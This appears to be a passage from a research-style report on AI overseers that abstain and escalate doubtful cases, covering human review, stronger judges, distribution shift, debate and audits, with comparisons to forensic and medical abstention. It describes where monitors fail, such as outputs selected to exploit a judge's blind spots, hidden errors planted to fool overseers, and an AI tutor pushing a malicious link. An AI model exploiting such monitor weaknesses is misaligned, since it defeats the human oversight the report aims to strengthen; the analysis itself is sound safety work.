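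Reviewers also need to know why a case has reached them. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but almost 40% of the escalated ones, so a reviewer who relies on its overall record will trust it far too much. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested the effect of such information on conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). People judged more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred the case but were not shown its prediction.

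Escalating only part of a case is riskier, because the overseer can leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller tasks, ask people about those on which its confidence was below 80%, and combine the answers. On the web-search questions with the lowest confidence, this method was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI. But it was wrong on all 17 transcripts of possible deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten tasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

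### Looking for more evidence first

The next judge can be the same model with more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge checks answers to factual questions. For escalated cases, the system adds the first three web search results to the prompt and applies a separate threshold to the new verdict.

The researchers tested four small open models as judges on four collections of questions. At a target error rate of 20%, the search helped most on questions that needed rare knowledge. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from another copy of itself, its coverage on Google search questions rose from 7% to 82%. On easier trivia questions, a larger judge covered 87% without the search and 100% with it. Answers from a stronger model were harder to judge. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers to the Google search questions, Qwen3-8B's coverage rose only from 22% to 47%.

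Getting one in five accepted verdicts wrong is a high error rate for oversight. At a target error rate of 5%, coverage was 1% or less on the search questions for every judge, with or without the web, and between 3% and 21% on the trivia questions. Extra evidence can therefore settle many of the cases on which the overseer would otherwise abstain only if the developer tolerates frequent errors.

Searching also made the judge more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases. This can be useful, since a page that contradicts a judge's belief should reduce its confidence. The second threshold stops such verdicts from being accepted automatically. Average error stayed at or below the target in every test. But the formal guarantee only covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, while the main procedure uses the calibration set to pick the best of many pairs. The researchers also give a stricter version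 that corrects for this.

Retrieval helps when the overseer lacks a published fact. It won't help much with a new program or an original argument, for which the missing evidence would have to come from running the program or doing an experiment. The study also dropped the cases marked "for human review" without having people judge them, so it provides no evidence about whether people could have done so.

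### Passing the case to a stronger AI judge

Like the calibrated cascade of Jung and colleagues, *JEV-as-a-Judge* starts with a cheap model and pays for a better one only when necessary. The cheap model, JEV, returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It costs about $0.04 per thousand judgments and usually answers in 0.15 seconds, compared with about $12 and 1.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

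The researchers compared JEV with GPT-6, the more expensive model, on 4,850 judgments about chatbot answers, difficult answer pairs and facts. On the 3,744 where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so escalating these would not improve accuracy. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. Escalating only these to GPT-6 would raise overall accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points.

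The table applies the gain formula to this comparison and to the two studies with people.

| Cases escalated | Share of all cases | First judge right | Next judge right | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful sentences, to crowd workers | 14.6% | 60.5% | 71.3% | +1.6 points |
| The same sentences, to crowd workers with evidence | 14.6% | 60.5% | 84.5% | +3.5 points |
| Low-confidence items of many kinds, to crowd workers | 12.8% | 37.7% | 35.2% | −0.3 points |
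| JEV's verdicts below 90% confidence, to GPT-6 | 22.8% | 67.7% | 75.0% | +1.7 points |

The researchers fixed the thresholds beforehand and then tested the full procedure on 1,610 answer pairs. JEV judged each pair in both orders and escalated 31% of them. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

The saving depends on how hard the cases are. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, where JEV alone was 14 points behind GPT-6, the system escalated 74% of the pairs. It had the same accuracy as GPT-6 but saved only a quarter of the cost. Escalating this many is what a well-calibrated overseer should do when it can't reliably judge most cases.

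Escalating a case to a second model, like adding a model to a panel, helps little if both models fail on the same cases. JEV gave its verdict a probability of 100% in 2,332 cases, and GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. Asking GPT-6 about all of these cases would therefore have changed almost nothing. JEV was right on 97.8% of them, so the two models shared roughly 50 errors by the reference labels, though some of those labels are doubtful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also describes work by Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that three cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. In that work, a cascade that started with JEV saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

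For some tasks, there may be no stronger model to escalate to. On 200 general chatbot responses without a source text to check against, JEV was right 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56%, both close to chance. Their average confidence was 91% and 96%, respectively. A confidence threshold would have escalated few of these cases, and the next judge's accuracy would also have been close to chance.

### Asking an expert

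Human experts are the usual last resort, but they should only be given cases where they can settle the doubt. If an AI judge is uncertain whether a joke is offensive because people disagree about it, one expert adds only one more opinion, so it would be better to collect several opinions or record the split. But one competent programmer can settle whether a program leaks passwords when the judge is uncertain because it can't follow the code.

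Lail's method of separating these two kinds of doubt is meant to direct expert labels to the cases where the judge lacks knowledge. Its results on real votes are unclear, so a developer can't yet rely on it for that.

A simpler check is to have two experts independently judge a random sample of the escalated cases. If they almost always agree, the abstentions probably reflect the AI judge's own limits, and one expert per case is enough. If they agree only slightly more often than chance, a single expert's verdict is unreliable. The check can mislead when both experts have learned the same mistake.

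Measuring how much the expert adds also requires reference labels that come from someone else or from what happens later, such as whether the program did leak passwords. If the expert's own answers serve as the labels, the expert is right 100% of the time by definition, and the formula exaggerates the gain.

### Reviewers' time

Each abstention uses time that human reviewers may not have. Xu and colleagues' raters took about three minutes per item and earned £15 an hour, so one answer cost about 74 pence and a majority vote of three raters about £2.20. A GPT-6 verdict in the JEV study cost just over one US cent. The tasks differ, but a gap this large explains why developers try other options before asking people.

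Raters with evidence worked more slowly than unaided raters but needed fewer hours per corrected verdict. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters gave about 25 ratings an hour. At that speed, 5.5 ratings on each of the 280 doubtful sentences take about 61 hours and correct a net 30 verdicts, or about two hours per corrected verdict. Raters with evidence gave about 15 ratings an hour on a set of lower-confidence sentences. At that speed, the work would take about 104 hours but correct around 67 verdicts, or about an hour and a half for each.

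Waiting times rise sharply as reviewers approach their limit. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random for one reviewer and take varying amounts of time. The average wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

wait = average handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. Suppose a case takes three minutes on average, so the reviewer can handle 20 an hour.

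| Cases arriving per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Raising abstentions from 18 to 19 an hour doubles the wait. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, but in a nearly full queue every new case also delays the ones behind it.

When more cases are waiting than reviewers can handle, they should be ranked by (p₂ − p₁) × (harm from an error), so that reviewers start where they can prevent the most harm. The remaining cases should get the safe default, such as blocking the action, until a reviewer is free. This is better than shortening the queue by lowering the threshold, which raises the error rate when nobody has time to notice and voids any guarantee that held for the old threshold.

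Reviewers may also become less accurate as they tire, which neither study with people measured. Jain and colleagues analysed at most the first 28 or 42 ratings from each person, depending on the round, and Xu and colleagues limited participants to about an hour. Their reviewers were therefore fairly fresh, while someone employed to clear a queue may spend all day on cases that an AI found too hard. In the DeepMind study, a fall of 11 points in the accuracy of unaided majorities would have cancelled the whole gain. A developer can check for fatigue by planting cases with known answers throughout the day and comparing reviewers' accuracy on them in the first and last hours.

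### When the expert cannot judge either

Human reviewers cannot settle every case. In the JEV study, a member of the research team reviewed disagreements between JEV and GPT-6 without seeing the reference labels or the models' verdicts. The reviewer could not decide between them on 11 of 69 difficult answer pairs and 7 of 29 ordinary ones. An overseer is most likely to escalate disputed cases like these.

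Requiring the expert to give a verdict on every escalated case hides which cases the expert can't judge. Suppose Overseer B from the earlier example escalates 400 of its 1,000 cases to an expert, who judges 300 of them with 15 errors and can't judge the other 100. B's own 600 accepted verdicts contain 30 errors, so there are 45 errors in 900 verdicts, or 5%, and 100 cases remain open. If the expert has to fill in a form that allows only two answers, and guesses on those 100 cases, about 50 of the guesses will be wrong. The developer then has 1,000 verdicts with an error rate of 9.5% and no way of telling the guesses from the rest.

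Someone must still decide how to act on an open case. If there is a safe default, such as blocking an action or holding back a release, it applies to these cases too. If waiting is dangerous, someone has to choose the option that would do less harm if it were wrong, and record that the choice did not rest on a reliable verdict.

More time or a different expert may settle some of these cases, so a second attempt is worthwhile when the stakes are high. But if the open cases are mostly of one kind, such as long proofs or arguments about a model's hidden goals, adding reviewers with the same training is unlikely to help. The developer should then stop giving the AI system tasks of that kind until there is a way to check them.

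## Checking that abstention still works when the cases change

A developer sets a threshold on one collection of cases and then uses it on others. The guarantee in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, like most of those described so far, assumes that both sets of cases come from the same source. This assumption can fail when users bring new kinds of cases, when the developer replaces the model under oversight, or when someone selects outputs because they satisfy the judge.

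If an overseer is unsure about the new cases, it escalates more of them, which takes reviewers' time but does little other harm. An overseer that is confident and wrong is more dangerous, because its errors never reach a reviewer. For example, Overseer B, with a threshold of 90%, accepts 600 verdicts on 1,000 familiar cases, and 30 of them are wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are instead of a new kind, on which B always reports 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. B then accepts 540 verdicts on the familiar cases, with 27 errors, and all 100 on the new ones, with 40 errors. Its selective error rises from 5% to 10.5%, but the expert receives 360 cases instead of 400, so B seems to have improved from the point of view of the people who handle escalations.

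*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which concerns language models solving reasoning problems, gives a limit on the damage. For any fixed threshold,

accepted errors after the change ≤ accepted errors before + distance

Both error figures are shares of all cases. The distance is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old source and its probability under the new one. In the example, accepted errors rise from 3% to 6.7% of all cases. The distance is at most 10% because 90% of the cases are unchanged, so the formula limits accepted errors to 3% + 10% = 13%. But a developer seldom knows the distance. If every case is of a new kind, the distance can be 100%, and the formula then gives no guarantee.

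### Confident errors on unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of such questions and unfamiliar ones, such as trivia or questions about news articles. When the model's confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. The model was less confident on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough, so using a single confidence threshold for both let through too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar ones.

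The model answered 40% to 50% of questions correctly for most unfamiliar kinds, so abstaining on everything unfamiliar would have been too cautious. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a small second model to predict when the first was right. The second model used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included questions of a third kind that did not appear in the test.

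At 80% accuracy, this raised coverage from 48% to 56%, while a perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. A version trained only on familiar questions reached 54%, so most of the gain came from the extra signals rather than from practice with unfamiliar questions. Without passage length, coverage fell to 52%. This fits Garris and Wilson's suspicion that an effective checker needs information from outside the system it checks.

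The practice questions helped most when they resembled the unfamiliar test questions. None of them helped much with questions that required several steps of reasoning. A developer can therefore prepare an overseer for changes that are easy to foresee, but should expect this practice to help less with other changes.

Kamath and colleagues also used the confidence scores to detect questions whose passages did not contain the answer. The second model scored 54%, compared with 49% for always giving the most common response. Noticing missing evidence is therefore a different skill from noticing one's own likely errors on new questions, and the planted cases described earlier test only whether an overseer notices missing evidence.

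Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, found the same problem in small language models that choose one answer from a list, as a judge does. They set thresholds for a target error rate of 10%, with the same kind of safety margin that Jung and colleagues used, and ran 27 tests on changed cases, covering nine kinds of change and three training runs. When they used the model's highest probability as its confidence, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 tests and the larger one in 5. A learned score that also took account of the number of options and the lead over the runner-up reduced these counts to 5 and 3. The tests shared many cases, so the counts are only a rough guide.

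On two of the collections, which had 77 and 20 options, no threshold could have helped much. Even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports still worse results for tasks such as extracting names from text. When the researchers applied thresholds certified on one dataset to another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Letting the threshold adapt during use did not solve the problem.

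A newer model can fail in the same way. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose from a list the legal ruling that fitted a case. When the list contained no correct ruling, it chose one anyway 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91% in those wrong choices. Abstaining below 90% confidence reduced the errors to about the level of a specialised model. But the developer needs labelled examples to find the threshold, so this works only for a change that somebody has already noticed.

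In studies of image recognition, abstention gradually became less useful as the images changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on increasingly distorted satellite and aerial images. As the distortion increased, abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy by less, and eventually lowered it for the most overconfident models. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found a similar decline, including in a test on cancer images from a different hospital. Temperature scaling improved calibration there but not the choice of cases to reject.

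### A new model and outputs selected by the judge

Replacing the model under oversight can increase the number of undetected errors even if the new model is better. Suppose the old model gets 200 of 1,000 tasks wrong and the overseer catches 180 of those errors. The new model gets 100 wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the overseer catches only 50. Undetected errors rise from 20 to 50, and a test on the old model's outputs would not reveal this increase.

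Selection can have the same effect without any change to the model. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers contain a flaw that the judge cannot see, and that these answers also sound better to the judge than any sound answer. If the developer takes one answer at random, it has a 2% chance of containing such a flaw. If the model writes 20 independent answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is

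1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The judge is as confident in each answer as before, but the selected answers are much more likely to be wrong. This happens only if the flaw raises an answer's score. If flawed answers only tied with the best sound ones, selection would not favour the flawed ones.

Training on a judge's verdicts applies this kind of selection repeatedly, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to concentrate where reviewers miss them. They add that these errors may become harder to spot over time, and that AI agents can produce more research than people can review carefully. If the agents design their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure can affect every later result that relies on it.

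Bowkis and colleagues argue that training should be expected to have this effect, but they do not measure how large it is. They acknowledge that many errors in current models' work are still fairly easy to catch. They propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. A developer could also use these papers to test an overseer's confidence, since the errors are known and the agent has placed them where the overseer is likely to miss them.

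### A protocol for human errors in unknown places

If training moves errors to wherever people are weakest, developers may not know where to look for them. The debate protocol of Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving (2025) does not require them to know. It assumes only that people are wrong on at most a share ε (epsilon) of questions. It works as follows:

1. One AI debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true. Another, Bob, argues that it is false. Their debate leads to smaller questions, which people answer.
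2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some of the possible questions, up to a share ε.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
4. The claim stands only if Alice can win anyway.

Suppose Alice's case for a false claim relies on mistaken human answers. If people make no more mistakes than the assumption allows, Bob can mark exactly the questions they got wrong and supply the right answers. Alice then loses, provided the debate would have worked with correct answers. This reasoning applies to debaters with unlimited ability. Hilton and Irving are less sure what happens with real debaters, which can find only errors simple enough for them to describe.

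Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so the protocol rejects some true claims. With 10,000 equally likely questions and an ε of 1%, he can change 100 answers. A true claim that rests on a single answer therefore fails, while one supported by 300 separate answers survives if any 150 of them would be enough. In effect, the protocol abstains on every claim whose support is too narrow, even if that support is sound.

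Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest using a frozen copy of Bob. The developer asks the copy whether it would mark a given question and resets it after each answer. The developer checks that the copy stays within the limit by asking it about a random sample of questions. The copy may need to have thought about a great many questions in advance, and Hilton and Irving have no firm solution to this.

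The protocol's main gap concerns which questions count towards ε. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a trained debater chooses its questions to win and may steer the judge towards areas where people are unreliable, which is the drift that worried Wei Dai. If 30% of its questions fall within that bad 1%, people will be wrong on 30% of what they are asked, and an allowance of 1% will be much too small.

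If the allowance is measured on ordinary questions instead, Bob could mark the whole bad region and correct every mistake in it, but he could also overwrite too much. Any specialised subject is also a tiny share of ordinary questions, so he could overwrite nearly all the answers in a debate about that subject, and few true claims would survive. A commenter gave the example of debates about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs, so Bob could overwrite every useful answer.

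The same commenter asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers. If the developer also knows which questions to sample, comparing these answers with ordinary ones gives some idea of the error rate. Another suggestion, described in the reply as less than ideal, was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little. This finds the largest allowance for error that keeps the protocol useful, but that allowance may still be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong.

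### A confidence gate that a company tested again

Squoosh, the company behind *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, retested its A/B-test judge on new cases. The judge collects 16 to 20 votes from the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, which sees the two versions of a web page in both orders. A *gate* accepts the majority's verdict only if the majority is large enough.

In the original data, the company compared the judge with A/B tests whose results were statistically significant. Without a gate, Cohen's kappa was 0.108, which chance alone could explain. When the gate required at least 80% of the votes to agree, kappa was 0.311 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.555), and coverage was 49% of the full collection of tests. The company calls this result exploratory because of how it chose the threshold.

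The retest used a stricter gate that required a unanimous vote. The company fixed the rules in advance and applied them to 109 A/B tests that it had not used for calibration, though it had run an earlier version of the judge on most of them. The judge gave a verdict on 33 and abstained on 76. Kappa was −0.100, with an interval from −0.200 to 0, compared with 0.349 for the unanimous gate on the calibration data.

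The judge was right on 25 of the 33 cases, or 76%. Always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 31, or 94%. The judge chose the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both cases where the old version had won. With so few wins for the old version, the kappa is very imprecise. The company had calculated beforehand that it would need about 140 accepted verdicts to confirm a real effect, so it treats the retest as inconclusive. The retest also does not directly test the looser gate that scored 0.311.

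Other signs of reliability looked excellent. Coverage was 30.3%, close to the 27.8% measured earlier. On 31 cases where both this run and an earlier one were unanimous, their verdicts always matched, though this agreement, like agreement among repeated samples, measures only consistency.

Human experts would have been little help. The company asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing to predict 50 results. They agreed with one another fairly well (average kappa 0.53), but their predictions matched the real results no better than chance (kappa −0.03). Their confident predictions were no better. The models and the experts probably share assumptions about what makes a good web page, and only real test results could show where those assumptions are wrong.

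### What theory offers when the cases can be anything

Some theories of abstention do not require new cases to resemble old ones. They are meant to identify doubtful cases before the system answers, whereas Overman and Bayati's adjustable caution reacts after harm has occurred.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) called one such approach "knows what it knows" learning. In its simplest form, the system starts with a list of candidate rules and answers only when all the remaining rules agree, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's method. Otherwise it abstains, learns the right answer and removes every rule that got the case wrong. If the list is finite and includes the correct rule, a unanimous answer is always right, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

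Each abstention removes at least one wrong rule, so with N rules the system abstains at most N − 1 times, which could mean 999 abstentions with 1,000 rules. A system that followed the majority of the remaining rules, and learned the right answer after every case, would make at most nine errors, all unflagged, because each error removes at least half of the remaining rules. Avoiding every unflagged error can therefore require many more abstentions than the number of errors it prevents. If no rule on the list is correct, the guarantee no longer holds, and the remaining rules may all agree on a wrong answer.

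Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) studied a system that has labelled old cases and sees a whole batch of unlabelled new cases before it answers any of them. The system fits a rule to the old cases, then searches for another rule that agrees with the first on the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. If the first rule were still wrong on many accepted cases, the search should find the correct rule, because that rule would disagree with the first on those cases.

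This method rarely answers a new case wrongly and rarely abstains on the old kind of case, even if an adversary picks the new cases. It assumes that the correct rule belongs to a family simple enough to learn from the available examples. The system may have to abstain on every case that is truly new, so a developer who needs answers to a new kind of question may get none.

Plaut and colleagues considered an agent that can ask a mentor for help and whose mistakes can be irreversible. They proved that, in general, any such agent must either keep asking about a fixed share of its decisions or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that can be learned from a sequence of examples, and knowledge about one situation carries over to similar ones, both the share of decisions that require help and the added risk compared with the mentor's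 own decisions approach zero as the run gets longer.

All three approaches assume something about the correct rule that a developer cannot check when the judge evaluates open-ended text. Those by Li and colleagues and by Plaut and colleagues also need someone who can answer the system's queries. These approaches are most useful for narrow tasks, such as checking permissions against a fixed set of rules. For broader tasks, developers have to watch for failures as they occur.

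### Auditing the overseer and deciding when to retest

The most direct check is to have a better judge audit a random sample of accepted verdicts. Reviewing only escalated cases would miss every confident error. As with reference labels, the auditor should not see the overseer's verdict first. If the model trains on the overseer's verdicts, the auditor's verdicts should stay out of that training, or the model may learn to satisfy the auditor too.

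Suppose an overseer accepts 1,000 verdicts a day and auditors check ten of them. The normal error rate is 2%, and the developer raises an alarm if a block of 100 audits contains seven or more errors. At the normal rate, about 0.4% of blocks cause a false alarm. If the error rate rises to 10%, a full block sets off the alarm about 88% of the time. But collecting those 100 audits takes ten days, during which the overseer accepts about 1,000 wrong verdicts, 800 more than usual.

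Rare failures are harder to find. If a new kind of case makes up 1% of accepted verdicts and the overseer gets every one of those cases wrong, the overall error rate rises only to about 3%, and a block sets off the alarm about 3% of the time. The developer should therefore audit more cases from new users, unfamiliar subjects and recently added tools. It should report a separate error rate for these extra audits or give them less weight in the overall rate.

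Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Available Guardrails* that monitoring reacts slowly even with many checks. They studied systems that sort users' requests into categories, and changed the correct answers to some requests without changing the requests. With a change of 2.5%, a monitor that checked 2,000 cases detected the problem only 11.3% of the time. Audits can limit how long a failure lasts, but they cannot protect the people affected before the failure is detected.

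The abstention rate is easier to monitor because it needs no labels. If B normally escalates 400 of its 1,000 daily cases, chance typically moves that number by about 15 in either direction. A fall to 360, as in the example with the new kind of case, would stand out after one day. The developer has to treat a fall, as well as a rise, as a warning. A steady rate is weak evidence that abstention still works, since Squoosh's judge abstained about as often in its retest as before.

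Tracking the mix of an overseer's verdicts can reveal changes in the cases that its confidence does not. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each answer appeared in groups of 50 decisions with its usual frequency. This detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct answers, while monitors that tracked confidence or case content missed them. The changes in this study did not make the models less accurate, so an alarm is a reason to check labelled cases, not proof of failure. The check can also miss errors that leave the mix of verdicts the same.

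Some events should trigger a retest without waiting for an alarm:

- a new version of the model under oversight, or further training on the overseer's verdicts;
- a change to the overseer's own model, instructions or confidence signal;
- a new language, subject, type of task or source of cases;
- a change in the rules that decide which answers are correct;
- a serious error among the confident verdicts, even if the average error rate is still within the target.

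The retest needs newly labelled cases from the changed situation, because repeating the test on the old calibration set can reveal a change in the overseer but not a change in the cases. If the developer uses the overseer to help select outputs, the test cases should come from the outputs that remain after selection.

New labels can show that an overseer has become much less useful. When the correct answers to 5% of requests changed, Priye and colleagues could restore accuracy on accepted answers to above 90% only by roughly halving coverage. When 10% changed, the recalibrated system abstained on every request. A developer who keeps the old threshold to preserve coverage accepts verdicts that the new evidence does not support.

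Until the retest is finished, the overseer should use the safe default for the affected cases, or at least a stricter threshold. Saeed and colleagues set one threshold on familiar cases and another on deliberately different ones, then applied the stricter of the two everywhere. The smaller model exceeded the 10% target in only 3 of the 27 tests, and the larger model in only 2. Using the stricter threshold reduced the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. The researchers noticed the advantage only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. If audits find errors among the overseer's most confident verdicts, the developer should stop accepting that kind of verdict.

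## Deciding whether the overseer passes

Every test or retest ends in a decision about whether to use the overseer, and that decision can depend on how the tester counts abstentions. Suppose Overseer B gets 1,000 cases, abstains on 400 and is wrong on 30 of the other 600. Its error rate is

- 5% if the tester leaves abstentions out (30 ÷ 600);
- 3% if the tester counts them as correct (30 ÷ 1,000);
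- 43% if the tester counts them as failures (430 ÷ 1,000).

An overseer can exploit any of the three ways of counting abstentions. If abstentions are left out, it can judge only the ten easiest cases and report an error rate of 0%. If they count as correct, it can get the same rate by abstaining on every case. If they count as failures, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. B could then cut its failure rate from 43% to 20% by answering all 1,000 cases and getting 200 wrong, but people would be relying on 170 more wrong verdicts.

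Reporting selective error and coverage together shows when an overseer judges only easy cases or guesses. An overseer that judges ten easy cases out of 1,000 has a coverage of only 1%, and one that guesses has a higher selective error. Multiplying the two numbers loses this information. A selective error of 5% at 60% coverage gives 3%, but so does a selective error of 30% at 10% coverage.

### Firearms examiners and "inconclusive"

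Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count inconclusive answers when calculating error rates. Firearms examiners compare the marks on two bullets, or on two cartridge cases, and answer "identification" (the same gun fired both), "elimination" (different guns did) or "inconclusive". How the inconclusives are counted affects criminal trials, because US judges consider a technique's error rate when they decide whether to admit expert testimony, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains.

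The largest study of examiners' accuracy comes from the FBI. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. The researchers knew the right answer to each comparison. They included inconclusives in the total but did not count them as errors. The table gives their error rates and two alternatives calculated from their counts.

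| Comparison | Share inconclusive | Error rate as reported | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets from different guns | 65.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Bullets from the same gun | 20.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases from different guns | 50.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Cartridge cases from the same gun | 23.9% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

The choice matters this much only because the examiners abstained so often. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) found that, in a handwriting study with fewer inconclusives, leaving them out raised the false positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Kukucka objected that keeping inconclusives in the total effectively counts them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that they don't count inconclusives as correct when they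 calculate how often examiners reach the right conclusion.

Critics think that examiners can avoid errors by answering "inconclusive". Dror and Langenburg (2018), in *Cannot Decide*, accept inconclusive answers that reflect proper caution but not those given when the evidence is good enough for a decision. Dror and Scurich later proposed counting unjustified inconclusive answers as errors and letting a panel of experts or the majority of examiners decide which cases were clear enough. Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, call the low error rates circular, because examiners do well on the comparisons they choose to judge. They add that many of the FBI's non-matching pairs differed in features that make elimination very easy.

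Defenders reply that an answer of "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so it can't be false. Damage or corrosion can destroy the marks, and Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who is unsure as a result should say so instead of guessing. In *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021) reject grading answers against anything other than the true source. The majority opinion of examiners can be a poor standard. Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints with 45 cases in which one examiner declared a match but the consensus was that there was none. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

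An abstention can do harm even though, as the defenders rightly say, it is not a false verdict. If the police test an innocent person's gun, an inconclusive result doesn't help to clear the owner as an elimination would. Examiners failed to eliminate almost two-thirds of the bullets from different guns. Some of these failures had nothing to do with the evidence, since 7% of the examiners worked in laboratories that don't allow eliminations based on fine marks alone.

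*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers stop looking for a single error rate and instead publish how often each answer (match, non-match or inconclusive) occurs for pairs from the same source and for pairs from different sources. It compares two hypothetical methods, both with error rates of 1%. The first is inconclusive on 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the second is inconclusive on 40% of same-source pairs and 10% of different-source pairs. An inconclusive result therefore suggests different sources if it comes from the first method and the same source if it comes from the second.

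An overseer's abstentions can also be evidence that an output is unsafe. If it abstains on 40% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones, a developer who releases the undecided outputs will release a disproportionate number of unsafe ones. The test report should therefore list correct verdicts, wrong verdicts and abstentions separately for safe and unsafe outputs.

Developers can also tell justified abstentions from unjustified ones more easily than forensic scientists can, because they can ask the overseer for its best guesses and plant cases that nobody could judge.

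### A medical trial that reported its missing results

The makers of IDx-DR, a medical AI system, had to deal with its abstentions before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would authorise it. The system examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and gives its result without a doctor interpreting the images. If the photographs are too poor, it abstains and reports "insufficient quality".

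Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They reported three main figures:

- *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the system flagged, was 87.2%, against a goal of 85%;
- *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system cleared, was 90.7%, against a goal of 82.5%;
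- *imageability*, the share of people for whom the system gave a result, was 96.1%.

Imageability is a form of coverage, and it depended on how much staff did to get usable photographs. Only 64.7% of participants had them at the first attempt. Staff could try again, and for 23.6% of participants they had to use eye drops to widen the pupils.

The first two figures cover only the 819 people who had both a result from the system and a reference diagnosis. Of these, 198 had the disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. Another 33 people had a reference diagnosis but no result, and ten of them had the disease. Sensitivity is 83.2% (173 ÷ 208), below the goal, if those ten count as missed, and 88.0% (183 ÷ 208) if they count as flagged.

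The right way to count these patients depends on what happens to them. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a clinic should immediately retest anyone without a result or refer them to an eye specialist. If clinics do this and patients attend, it is fair to count the ten as flagged. The 23 healthy people without a result then count as unnecessary referrals, which lowers the observed specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%.

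A further 40 people had no reference diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues left them out of the main analysis but also calculated the worst case, in which the system was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity would then be 80.7% and specificity 89.8%, still high enough to rule out performance at or below the minimums they had set in advance (75% and 77.5%). A tester can run both analyses for an overseer when experts fail to supply some reference labels.

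The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. For a later version, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists "diagnosability" as a primary measure alongside sensitivity and specificity, so the company also had to demonstrate coverage.

### When abstentions fall on one kind of case

Abràmoff and colleagues could not analyse 73 people. Almost half of them had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the people they could analyse. Coverage can therefore be much lower for people with cataracts, even when it is 96% overall.

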